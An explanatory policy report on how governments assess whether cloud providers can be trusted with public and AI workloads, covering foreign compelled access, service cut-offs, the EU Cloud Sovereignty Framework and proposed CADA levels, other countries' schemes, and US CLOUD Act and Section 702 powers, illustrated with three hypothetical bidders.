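# Judging whether a cloud provider can be trusted with government and AI workloads

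## What a government is judging when it judges a cloud provider

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and software over a network from a company that owns and operates them. The customer uses part of the company's large stock, taking more when demand rises and giving it back afterwards. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a US standards text that Australia's government also refers to, describes it as "on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources".

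The provider is the company that sells the service, together with any local subsidiary that signs the contract. Its home government is the one whose law binds the provider or the company that controls it. Three US companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known in the industry as hyperscalers because of their size, control about two thirds of the world market for cloud computing power, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). For most countries, then, the largest bidders have a foreign home government. A public body that wants to put tax files or hospital systems on such a service has to judge both the company and its home government before anything has gone wrong.

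### What the provider runs

The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a proposed EU regulation, defines three kinds of cloud service by what the customer gets. An infrastructure service provides raw processing, storage and networking, usually as virtual machines, which are simulated computers on which the customer installs its own operating system. A platform service adds the tools for building and running applications. An application service is finished software, such as office programs or videoconferencing. The more of the work the provider does, the more it tends to see of the customer's data. A ministry that rents only storage can encrypt its files before uploading them, but an email provider normally needs to read messages to search and sort them.

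All of this runs in data centres, which providers group into regions. A data centre's location is the easiest fact to establish about a cloud service, but buyers can conclude less from it than they tend to hope, because engineers administer the machines remotely, often from another country. The UK government's guidance *Multi-region cloud and software-as-a-service* (2025) warns departments that support commonly follows a "follow-the-sun" pattern, with teams around the world, and that backups may be kept in a different region from the live data. It also warns that billing data and metadata (data about the data) often travel between regions even when the customer has picked one.

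The provider, or whoever writes its software, also sends out continual updates, which can change what the service does. Subcontractors may hold some of the same access. Telemetry, the logs and measurements that show operators how a system is running, may flow to a monitoring service abroad. In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie (2026) treat telemetry, outside sign-on systems and remote support as ways that control of a service leaves a country while the data stays there.

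With an AI workload, a customer has more to lose and fewer places to move its work. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, using a very large body of data. For a large model, this takes a great many specialised chips running together. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Running the finished model on new inputs needs less computing, and a small language model can run on an ordinary computer, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The weights need protection because anyone with a copy can run the model. The latest AI chips are not in every region, according to the UK guidance, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds that power, cooling and network delay all limit where such work can move. A ministry that loses its provider halfway through a training run might therefore be unable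 to finish it elsewhere, even with a perfect backup.

### Four ways for trust to fail

Suppose a health ministry needs a provider to host the country's patient records and the training of a model that will help doctors diagnose disease from them. It has three bids. Bidder A is a domestic firm, Bidder B is the local subsidiary of a US hyperscaler, and Bidder C is a joint venture under local control that runs software licensed from B's parent. Specific bidders are useful here because the risks differ from one to the next.

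Compelled access is a government's use of legal power to make a provider hand over a customer's data. PPC Land reported that on 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities in this way, and he could not. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* also records Microsoft's standing answer that it would challenge such a demand, but an American court would still decide the outcome. So the ministry needs to know which governments can give orders to which company, and whether the provider can read the data at all. Customer-held keys, which are encryption keys that the provider cannot use alone, affect whether it can.

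They do nothing about a cut-off, which is when a government measure or the provider's own decision suspends or degrades a service. If the service is down, a hospital can't use the records on it, encrypted or not. The ministry should ask whether it has a recent copy elsewhere in a format that other systems can read, and how long local staff could keep the service going without help or updates from abroad. Bidder C looks strong on compelled access if its owners really are beyond the reach of US law, but it may be little better than B on cut-off, since the same American company writes the software for both.

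Guarding against entry by staff or intruders is ordinary computer security, and the owner's nationality is a poor guide to how well a provider does it. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, asks providers in *Cloud computing security for cloud service providers* (2014, updated January 2024) to check employees' backgrounds in proportion to their access and to send logs of staff actions to people who have no other privileges or job roles. Bidder A might be the weakest of the three here if it is small and cannot afford a separate team to read logs.

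The provider may also use the data for its own purposes. The UK government's *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014) warned public bodies that some cloud agreements let the provider use customers' data "for marketing or other purposes". Training the provider's own AI models is now an obvious example, and patient records would be valuable for it. A ministry can permit this use by signing the contract, without any foreign order or intrusion, so judging the risk means examining the contract and the data that telemetry carries.

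The Australian document also matches remedies to risks one by one, and it shows how little a remedy for one risk can help with another. If a provider closes a customer's account, the agency wants immediate notice and at least a month for the customer to download its data. For the provider's bankruptcy "or other legal action", it lists only a contract term under which the customer keeps legal ownership of the data. That term should help against creditors, but it would not obviously help against a court order, since a court can require a company to produce a copy of something that belongs to someone else.

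Reducing one risk can increase another. Keeping everything inside the country may narrow foreign access to the data, but it also concentrates the risk of losing the service. The UK guidance gives the example of a department whose services all run from one provider's London region and could all go down together. Stark and Wilkie give a wartime example, citing Amazon's public reports that drone strikes in 2026 hit or landed near its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and badly impaired two of its clusters of data centres in the Emirates. A customer there with a strict rule against moving data abroad would have had to decide, during the emergency, who had the authority to break it.

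### Criterion, evidence and threshold

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Its notes add that the relevant characteristics depend on the context and the particular service, that organisations can be trustworthy as well as products, and that verification includes measurement and demonstration by "objective evidence". A provider that had behaved perfectly for ten years would not meet this definition if nobody outside could check its behaviour.

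The definition is still very general and leaves open whose expectations count. The ministry, its patients and a foreign police force expect different things of Bidder B. ISO/IEC is developing a more specific standard on trustworthiness in cloud computing, but it was still listed as a committee draft in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

To use the definition, a buyer has to distinguish criteria, evidence and thresholds, which are easy to confuse in tender documents. A criterion is a property that matters, for example that only staff with a current need can reach the patient records. Evidence is anything that helps the buyer judge whether a bidder has that property. A threshold is the point at which the buyer accepts the bidder. The Australian agency's threshold for this example is that the provider must re-approve each employee's privileged access every three months.

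The British guidance of 2014 explains how far a customer can rely on each kind of evidence. If the provider only describes its controls, the customer depends on its honesty. A contract adds an obligation, though a vague clause may be unenforceable. A certificate may show only that a control exists, or even just that there is a policy about it. Independent testing can show that the control works, but only at the time of the test. A ministry that lists "holds a security certificate" as a criterion in a tender is therefore treating evidence of security as security itself, and a bidder could pass without having the protection the ministry cares about.

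Setting a threshold is a different kind of decision, because evidence can't settle how much risk a government should accept. The UK lets departments keep data classified OFFICIAL overseas if the legal and security arrangements are satisfactory. Its National Cyber Security Centre advises that public cloud services were not designed to give the protection that SECRET and TOP SECRET material needs. The provider and the evidence about it may be the same in both cases.

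### From Snowden to a list of criteria

Governments first worried about who could access their data. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that showed how widely the agency collected communications, including from American internet companies. Those companies' foreign customers learned that a provider could be competent and as honest as the law allowed, and still give its home government access to their data.

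By 2019 the argument had moved to the suppliers of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The United States was pressing its allies to limit the role of Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, arguing that Beijing could use its equipment for spying, which Huawei denied. Officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague that May. The resulting Prague Proposals were non-binding and named no supplier, as BusinessLive's *Security officials agree on plans for 5G* (2019) reported. The proposals, published in the Government of the Czech Republic's *Prague 5G Security Conference announced series of recommendations*, state that cyber security "cannot be regarded as a purely technical issue". They recommend that governments weigh the risk that a third country will influence a supplier, considering the country's model of governance and whether it has signed agreements on security, cybercrime or data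 protection. They also call for transparent ownership and for assessments that consider the rule of law.

These ideas also apply to cloud services, but the problem is worse because a cloud provider operates the equipment itself and holds the data, whereas a 5G supplier sells equipment that somebody else usually operates.

The fullest attempt to apply them to cloud services is *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness*, published in 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. By then, people feared that services could be cut off as well as that data could be accessed. In it, Nigel Cory describes American officials' concern that in a war China could "flick the switch" on services with Chinese connections.

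Cory's technical criteria include whether a provider uses international security standards and is certified, preferably by outside auditors. They also cover how governments access data, in law and in practice, and whether the provider publishes transparency reports on the number of government demands it received and how it answered them. The last two criteria are whether the provider's home government could take operational control of the service and whether the provider cooperates with the local cyber security authorities. Cory concedes that many Chinese providers also use the international standards, so the technical half of the list is not enough on its own to judge whether a provider can be trusted.

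The legal criteria concern the provider's home country. The first is whether its law protects data against the state and allows a company to challenge a demand. The second is whether its courts are independent enough to enforce those protections. Cory cites an index of constraints on government power in which China ranks 134th of 142 countries. The third is whether the country has joined relevant agreements, such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the OECD's declaration on government access to privately held data, or a defence alliance like NATO. Cory calls these agreements "essentially proxies", and they are rather loose ones, since NATO membership is a sign of friendly relations but does not show whether an American warrant can reach a health ministry's records.

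Amazon Web Services paid for part of the work on ITIF's paper, as the acknowledgements disclose, and ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and the AI company Anthropic among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. American cloud companies stand to gain if governments adopt criteria of this kind instead of the nationality tests that ITIF opposes. Much of the list has a precedent in the Prague text, so the funding is a better reason to look for gaps than to reject the list. The list hardly addresses the provider's own use of customer data, except through a commercial privacy scheme among the international agreements, and it has no separate criteria for AI training. Public authorities have since drawn up their own schemes, including the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of 2025 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) that it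 proposed in June 2026.

Bidder B, a US hyperscaler, would probably do well on ITIF's list. It has the certificates and publishes the transparency reports, and its home government has signed most of the agreements. It could still be unable to give the guarantee that the French senators asked for. Bidder C is harder to assess because the list covers the provider and its home government. C's home government is the ministry's own, but C depends on updates from a company under American law. The closest Cory comes to this problem is a remark that makers of connected devices can have outside auditors check their software updates for code planted at a government's behest.

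## The criteria governments have written down

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to judge a bidder much like Bidder C when it sought cloud services for the EU's own institutions. For that tender it wrote the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which grades and scores independence from non-EU control. The Commission's later proposal, CADA, would give public bodies across the EU a common set of criteria with legal force.

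### Grading and scoring a bid

The framework has eight objectives. The table lists them with their weights and adds a worked example for Bidder C, using made-up fractions.

| Objective | What the evaluator looks at | Weight (%) | Bidder C's fraction of the points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Where decision-makers sit, sources of finance, protection against takeover | 15 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
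| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws that reach across borders | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Data and AI | Customer's control of encryption, place of processing, origin of AI models | 10 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Operational | Whether EU staff can run and support the service alone | 15 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware, firmware and software | 20 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Technology | Open standards, open licences, documentation | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
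| Security and compliance | Certificates, monitoring from within the EU, ability to patch alone | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy, carbon, water, reuse of hardware | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 58.5 |

For each objective, the Commission gives the bid a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 and also awards points.

At SEAL-0, non-EU parties have exclusive control and foreign law governs everything. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, which the Commission calls data sovereignty, EU law is enforceable, but non-EU parties keep indirect control and the service still depends on them in important ways. At SEAL-3, non-EU control is marginal. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control and no critical dependency outside the EU.

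The SEAL works as a gate. The tender documents set a minimum for each objective, and the Commission rejects any bid that falls short on even one. The points then help to rank the bids that are left. For each objective, the Commission divides the points earned by the maximum available and multiplies the result by the weight. The Sovereignty Score is the sum of the eight products:

Sovereignty Score = Σ (points on objective *n* ÷ maximum points on objective *n*) × weight of objective *n*

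For Bidder C this gives 58.5 out of 100. The score counts towards the bid's quality mark, so it does not decide the award by itself.

A bidder that earns nothing on the legal objective and full marks on the other seven would score 90, far ahead of C. The Commission would still reject it in a tender with a minimum of SEAL-2, because the same answers determine both the points and the SEAL, and a provider fully exposed to foreign orders could not reach SEAL-2 on the legal objective.

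Ten per cent is a surprisingly low weight for that objective, given how much of the political argument is about foreign law. The European Commission says it chose the weight because its tender already contained significant safeguards on law and security. The effect on the ranking is still odd, because C could gain ten points, as many as the whole legal objective is worth, by raising its supply-chain fraction from 0.4 to 0.9. This does little harm while the gate is in place, but a ministry that copied the weights without the gate could easily rank the bidder with 90 points first.

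### The first tender

The European Commission announced in April 2026 that four bidders had won contracts. *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (European Commission, 2026) puts the value at up to €180 million over six years. Bidders had to meet at least SEAL-2, and the Commission wanted several providers so that it would not depend on one.

Three of them reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, which belongs to the Schwarz retail group; the French company Scaleway; and a partnership of Luxembourg's Post Telecom with the French firms OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a partnership led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. EU companies operate the service, but the technology is Google's, so this is a real example of Bidder C.

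The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in June 2026, explains what the two grades mean in practice. If a SEAL-2 provider loses access to the foreign technology it relies on, the service continues but gets no more updates or security patches. A hospital could still open patient records, but its software would become less safe each month. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue. On the legal objective, SEAL-2 accepts separate companies as a form of isolation and allows limited exposure to export controls, while SEAL-3 requires that no non-EU legislation apply.

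The Commission's announcement described SEAL-3 services as immune from supply chain disruption by non-EU parties. That seems too strong, because the guidance describes SEAL-4 as "not today relevant" on the grounds that Europe depends on others for chips and hardware, and nothing in the SEAL-3 requirements removes that dependence. A SEAL-3 provider may be able to keep its existing servers running through a dispute, but it would have trouble buying new ones. A customer training a large AI model would notice the shortage early.

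The guidance also indicates how much work a serious assessment takes. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) gives the number of criteria behind the score as 48, although the guidance refers to 43 questions in the version used for the tender. Nine of those questions concern only the contractors and subcontractors as companies. Another 19 are repeated for every technical layer of the service, so an evaluator can notice, for instance, that a provider with its own storage software relies on a foreign firm for sign-on. Evaluators also examine the bidder's subcontractors and suppliers.

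Most of the answers came from the bidders themselves. The European Commission lists this among the lessons of the tender because its evaluators had to do a lot of checking, and it wants more standard questions and evidence next time. A small country's health ministry would find this checking a far greater burden than the Commission did.

### CADA's four levels

CADA replaces the score with four Union assurance levels. A provider must meet every criterion of a level, so a strong result on one cannot offset a weak result on another. The table summarises Annex II of the proposal (European Commission, *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

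| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company seat | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Location | Infrastructure and assets in the EU unless the buyer asks otherwise | Infrastructure, assets and staff in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Customer data | In the EU unless the buyer asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
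| Staff | No nationality rule | Screening and EU citizenship if the buyer needs them | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Technical support | Possible from abroad, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Also only by EU residents and firms free of foreign control | As level 3 |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards | Not allowed, except from "associated" countries | Not allowed |
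| Foreign sanctions | No rule | Foreign owner must not make the provider apply them, unless EU or national law accepts them | As level 2, for providers from associated countries | No separate rule, since foreign control is out |
| Foreign software | No general rule | Allowed, with code audits, blocks on remote interference and a migration plan | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development or maintenance |
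| Training of foreign AI on usage data | No rule | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

**Location.** A hyperscaler's local subsidiary already meets the level 1 rule on the company's seat. The rule on customer data covers metadata and telemetry as well as the customer's files. At level 4, the buyer can no longer make exceptions for data that a risk assessment marks as sensitive. Other data stays under the level 3 rule, because providers must also satisfy the lower levels.

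**Personnel.** Level 2 requires staff inside the EU to start and carry out all technical support, which rules out "follow-the-sun" support. Level 3 makes EU citizenship compulsory for these staff. This may reduce the risk that a foreign state puts pressure on its own nationals, but it doesn't stop an EU citizen from following instructions from a foreign head office. For that risk, the buyer has to rely on the criterion about control.

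**Control.** At level 1, a foreign owner is a problem only if its home country requires companies to tell the authorities about software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such rules since 2021, so the criterion probably excludes Chinese-controlled providers but not American ones. Levels 2 and 3 also include this criterion.

A foreign-controlled provider at level 2 must also show that it has taken legal, technical and organisational measures to ensure that its owner does not restrict its ability to deliver the service, and that no foreign country or company can access customer data or disrupt or degrade the service. The measures must also prevent the owner from using its control to make the provider carry out foreign sanctions, embargoes or similar measures, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law. These conditions cover both compelled access and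 cut-off, so Bidder B would have to show that neither could happen through its parent.

From level 3, the provider and its subcontractors must be free of foreign control. But levels 3 and 4 apply this rule only to subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information, whereas level 2 counts every direct subcontractor that helps deliver the service. A foreign-controlled firm that does other work, perhaps running the building's power and cooling, could therefore stay in a level 3 service under the weaker level 2 safeguards. The day after the proposal came out, CISPE, a European cloud trade body, complained about subcontractor loopholes in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), though it praised the definitions at level 3 and above.

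The ban also leaves a risk for European companies with branches abroad. If Bidder A has an American subsidiary, a US court might try to reach A's data through it. From level 2 upwards, A must therefore separate itself from the subsidiary legally, technically and organisationally.

**Software.** From level 2, the provider must give its auditor a software bill of materials, a list of the components in its software. If a foreign company owns and licenses a component, the provider must block any remote feature that could disrupt the system, including during updates. Parts that matter for security need source code audits. The provider must also have a plan for switching to an alternative if the vendor fails or a foreign government restricts it. Annex II does not require anyone to test this plan, though carrying it out would be much harder than having one.

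Level 4 is far stricter. No foreign country or company may have effective control over the software's design or maintenance, including the power to influence which security problems get fixed first. Bidder C would fail level 4 but might pass level 3, which accepts licensed American software with the right safeguards, as long as the auditor does not count C's dependence on the licence as control. The real joint venture in the Commission's tender helped its partnership reach SEAL-2, the lowest passing grade. A service of the same type could therefore barely pass one scheme and reach the second-highest level in the other.

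**AI training.** From level 2 up, nobody may use data generated by using the service to train or fine-tune an AI system operated by a foreign country or a foreign-established company. This rule covers the provider's own use of data more fully than ITIF's list did, but it leaves gaps. Because Bidder A is European, it could still train its own models on usage data. The wording might also allow Bidder B, an EU-established subsidiary, to do so if B, rather than its American parent, operated the model.

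The proposal's list of audit evidence suggests a broader intention. The list includes contract terms that let the provider use data only to deliver the service, which would rule out both cases. But it is only indicative, so a health ministry that wants this protection should write it into its own contract.

Annex II excludes hardware completely. The servers have to be in the EU, but the level doesn't depend on who designed their chips or wrote the firmware sold with them, unless an auditor treats that firmware as software. The Cloud Sovereignty Framework, by contrast, gives the highest weight to supply chain, which includes both chips and firmware. Excluding hardware makes level 4 achievable, which SEAL-4 currently is not, but it also means a buyer can't infer from level 4 whether the provider could replace its AI chips during an export ban.

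A separate part of the proposal covers hardware. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give some credit for components designed or made in the EU, but this credit may not be decisive.

### Who checks, and which countries could be exempt

At level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity, for which it takes legal responsibility. A national authority then examines the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized enterprise. Those enterprises' statements count automatically throughout the EU.

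From level 2 upwards, the provider must pay for an independent audit and receive a positive opinion. Under the Commission's proposal, the auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the previous year. The national authority where the provider has its head office reviews the audit within 60 days, and authorities in other member states then get another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. An auditor then reviews the result every year, and the provider must report important changes, such as a new owner, as soon as possible.

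Level 3 has an exception to the ban on foreign control. The Commission could name "associated" third countries whose companies may apply, if the country meets all of these conditions:

- The EU has formally found its protection of personal data adequate.
- It has no measures that would use control over a provider to get around EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It has no measures that could force a provider to disrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
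- It has no measures that hold back the provider's state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to EU cloud services.
- It gives EU-controlled services equivalent access to its own public contracts.

A provider from such a country would still have to show the four results required at level 2. The Commission could also withdraw the status, which would leave public bodies with a level 3 service that no longer qualified.

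The condition on sanctions and disruption is very demanding if the Commission reads it literally, because a government would fail it by having the relevant power, even if it had never used it. The United States has sanctions and export control laws that bind its companies, so it seems very unlikely to qualify. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans while preparing the proposal, can also impose sanctions. To qualify, they would probably need the Commission to decide that their sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law, perhaps because those sanctions mostly match the EU's own.

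### How much public work each level would cover

Member states would decide which level each public activity needs. Within a year of CADA's entry into force, and every two years after that, they would assess which activities matter for public order. These include defence, policing and justice, and parts of health, energy and transport, and they would need level 2, 3 or 4. The assessment would have to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the consequences of foreign access or a service failure. If a public body had to change provider as a result, it would have at most 12 months to do so, as far as technically feasible.

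The European Commission expects few public sector uses to need the top levels. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that 70% would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. These are shares of uses, so they are a poor guide to spending. A water company's billing system and its water monitoring system would count as two uses, whatever each costs.

The evidence behind the estimate is thin. The Commission talked to three public authorities that represent about 200 buyers. It also used estimates from France's SecNumCloud scheme, whose designers thought about 10% of uses needed something stricter than SecNumCloud. They thought SecNumCloud should cover between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining 90%, which is 18% to 22.5% of all uses. The Commission settled on 20% for level 2, while admitting that the French criteria differ from its own.

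The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* records that the board, which reviews the Commission's work internally, gave two negative opinions on drafts of the impact assessment before a positive one on the third attempt. Even then, the board asked for a better discussion of how representative the percentages are. They are best treated as rough order-of-magnitude guesses. The real shares will depend on 27 governments, some of which already rely heavily on American providers and may be reluctant to conclude that their own systems need level 3.

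The proposal is also not yet law, according to the European Parliament's briefing, last updated on 18 November 2026. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and most of the rules would apply only a year after it enters into force. The levels may change considerably before a ministry can use them in a tender.

### A floor or a ceiling

Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, objected in November 2026 that the levels set a maximum rather than a minimum and that level 2 leaves room for hyperscalers.

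The article on procurement gives some support to the first complaint. Under it, public bodies whose work does not affect public order "shall use" services recognised at level 1. Elsewhere the Commission calls this a minimum, and a level 3 service would satisfy it. It is less clear whether a town council could insist on level 3 for its school records when the national risk assessment required only level 1. A rejected bidder might argue that the demand was disproportionate, and the Commission's aim of harmonising the rules across the EU would help the bidder's case. If the Parliament and the Council want the required level to be only a minimum, they could settle the matter by adding that any buyer may ask for a higher one.

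A public body may also choose an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if following the rules would be disproportionately expensive. The last exception could become important because moving away from an established provider is nearly always expensive.

The complaint about hyperscalers depends on how auditors would interpret level 2's requirement for measures to ensure that foreign access to customer data "is prevented". If that means access must be impossible, a company under American control would struggle to pass, since Microsoft's representative could not guarantee this to the French Senate. Customer-held keys might be enough for stored files, but level 2 also requires that a cut-off be prevented. If auditors instead accept a reasonable set of precautions, such as a separate company with European staff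 and a promise to fight foreign orders in court, hyperscalers could qualify fairly easily.

The Commission's documents are ambiguous about whether foreign-controlled providers can meet its criteria. The proposal says that the special versions of services that providers have launched for Europe do not solve the problems of foreign legal reach and disruption. But level 2 includes detailed safeguards for foreign-controlled providers, which would be pointless if none could pass. The Commission also writes that EU providers can "more readily" show compliance at levels 1 and 2, which implies that others can show it with more effort.

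Its main argument for allowing this discretion is proportionality. Most public services, in its view, do not need the highest levels, and a risk assessment that ignored the market could require services that nobody sells. Three non-EU hyperscalers have over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission also has to respect international procurement agreements, which allow restrictions to protect public order only where necessary.

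This is a good argument for a lenient level 1. It is less convincing for level 2, which covers activities that governments have already identified as important to public order. If a foreign government can interrupt such a service, the lack of an alternative justifies a temporary exception, which CADA already provides, but it does not justify certifying that disruption has been prevented. It would be better to keep the strict reading of level 2 and let buyers use the exception openly, so that everyone can see where the dependence remains.

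### How other governments treat foreign control

Few governments have anything as elaborate as CADA. Germany's IT Security Law 2.0 often comes up in this discussion, although it covers critical infrastructure components rather than cloud contracts as such. The table compares it with the original versions of schemes in three countries outside the EU.

| Country | Scheme | Treatment of foreign control |
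|---|---|---|
| Germany | IT Security Law 2.0 (2021) | The interior ministry can forbid a critical component, and may consider whether a foreign government controls its maker. The maker must also declare that it is trustworthy. |
| United States | FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, and separate rules for classified contracts | FedRAMP assesses security and has no general ban on foreign owners. For classified work, a foreign-owned company must first accept measures that limit its owner's influence. |
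| Australia | Hosting Certification Framework (2021) | At the top level, the provider must let the government set conditions on its ownership and control. Foreign ownership does not rule it out. |
| Japan | ISMAP, the government's register of assessed cloud services (2020) | The provider discloses its shareholders and the risk that foreign law gives others access to data. The ministry that buys the service judges the risk. |

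The German law's test is control by a foreign government, including its armed forces. A private American parent company does not meet that description, although the law also lets the ministry consider wider security interests. CADA's levels 3 and 4 exclude control by any foreign company, which rules out both Bidder B and a state-owned supplier. Neither approach is obviously right, because the German test could miss a private company that has to obey its government's orders, while CADA's test treats every foreign owner alike unless the Commission has given its country associated status.

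The Australian and Japanese schemes are cheaper to run and keep more bidders in the competition. Under the Japanese scheme, the health ministry would know about Bidder B's American parent and would have to decide whether that mattered. That works if the ministry has lawyers who can judge how far American law reaches. Australia's conditions would help if someone tried to buy Bidder A next year, but they would offer little protection against a legal order to an owner the government had already accepted.

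## What statutes and courts say a home government can demand

Japan's scheme leaves the buying ministry to judge how far foreign law reaches. For Bidder B, the ministry has to read several American statutes, because prosecutors, intelligence agencies and sanctions officials each have their own powers over a provider. Each power has a different legal test, and the provider's chances of resisting vary from one to another.

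### The CLOUD Act

American prosecutors obtain data from providers under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In one drugs investigation, they used it to demand emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the 1986 law did not reach data stored abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 and made it moot, as *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) recounts.

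A sentence that Congress added to the 1986 law requires a provider to disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. Justia's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021) reproduces the text.

The duty falls on companies that let users send messages or that offer storage or processing to the public, and hyperscalers do both. A cloud built for a single government might not count as a service to the public, although an ordinary subpoena could probably still apply to the company that provides it.

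An American court must also have jurisdiction over the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the Act, stresses that Congress did not extend jurisdiction to any new firms. American courts clearly have jurisdiction over a company located in the United States. For a foreign company, the court looks at its dealings with the country, and is more likely to find jurisdiction the more deliberately the company has sought American customers. Bidder A could therefore be subject to American jurisdiction even without an American subsidiary, for example if it sells hosting to companies in Texas.

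"Control" is the hardest part of the test because Congress did not define it. American courts have long used the term in civil lawsuits, where some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents and others ask whether it could get them in practice. Bidder B's parent would probably have control under either test, since it owns the subsidiary and its engineers run the platform. Bidder C's licensor has no legal right to the patient records, but if its engineers can log in to fix faults, a court that uses the practical test might order it to produce them. Under CADA, control instead concerns who can decide a company's strategy. C could therefore satisfy a CADA auditor on ownership and still have records that an American company could obtain.

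The American legal test does not depend on where data is stored. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that it cannot, because large providers split data up and move it between countries, and sometimes do not know where a given file is. The department also points out that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires more than 60 countries to be able to compel companies on their territory to produce data the companies control, with no exception for data stored abroad. It lists France, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim this power. The EU's e-evidence rules, which apply from August 2026, let prosecutors in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another, wherever the data is. The American law is unusual mainly because so many of the world's cloud companies are subject to it.

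Prosecutors need a warrant to read the contents of an account. A judge must first find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The white paper calls this standard perhaps the toughest in the world, and it does bar prosecutors from copying a whole hospital system just to see what they find. But the department wrote the paper to defend its own powers, and the paper focuses mainly on contents. Prosecutors can get records of who logged in and when with a court order that requires less proof, and they need only a subpoena for basic subscriber details.

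A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand for contents. The CLOUD Act created a procedure for this with a 14-day deadline, but it is available only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. In other cases, the provider has to rely on comity, the courts' practice of giving some weight to another country's interests. The judge balances those interests against those of the United States and may still enforce the order.

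The United States has had CLOUD Act agreements in force with the United Kingdom since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024. Each side removes legal barriers that would stop its providers from answering the other side's orders, so British police, for example, can send an order straight to an American company. The orders must concern serious crime and specific accounts, and a judge or other independent authority must be able to review them. American orders under the British agreement may not target people in Britain.

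That last limit protects a British ministry less than it seems to, because it covers only orders made under the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice says both countries may still use their ordinary legal powers outside it. The department expected the agreements to help foreign police more than American police. For a ministry, the main benefit may be that its provider can use the special procedure for objecting.

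### Section 702 and its uncertain status

Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies could collect foreign intelligence without evidence of a crime by making providers hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how Section 702 surveillance works. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets the rules for choosing targets and handling the results. A special court reviews the rules in secret and can approve them for up to a year. The government then sends directives to providers, and the agencies choose individual targets without going back to a judge. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

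The agencies select targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, so the health minister's mailbox is a more natural target than a database of X-rays. However, a provider may have to hand over stored files as well as messages.

The law behind these demands lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection continues. A transition clause keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, dates the special court's latest approvals to 17 March 2026. Providers therefore have to comply until March 2027. They can challenge a directive in that court, which can hold them in contempt if they ignore its orders.

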